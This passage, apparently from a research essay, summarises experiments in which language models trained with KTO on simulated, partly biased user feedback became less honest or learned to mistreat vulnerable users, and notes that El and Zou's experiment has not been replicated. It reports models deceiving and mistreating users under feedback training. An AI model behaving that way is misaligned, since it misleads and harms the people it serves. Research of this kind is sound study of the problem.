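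*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) also used KTO with simulated users, some of them biased, and then measured honesty on a separate benchmark. Qwen 2.5 7B became substantially less honest when nearly 40% of the users were biased. That share is far larger than the 2% in the therapy experiment, but the two experiments measured different effects. A few vulnerable users can be enough to teach a model to mistreat people like them, while making it less honest in general may take many more.

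No one appears to have published a direct replication of El and Zou's experiment or asked their trained models ordinary questions. Either would take little computing time, since each training run takes only an hour or two on a single graphics processor.
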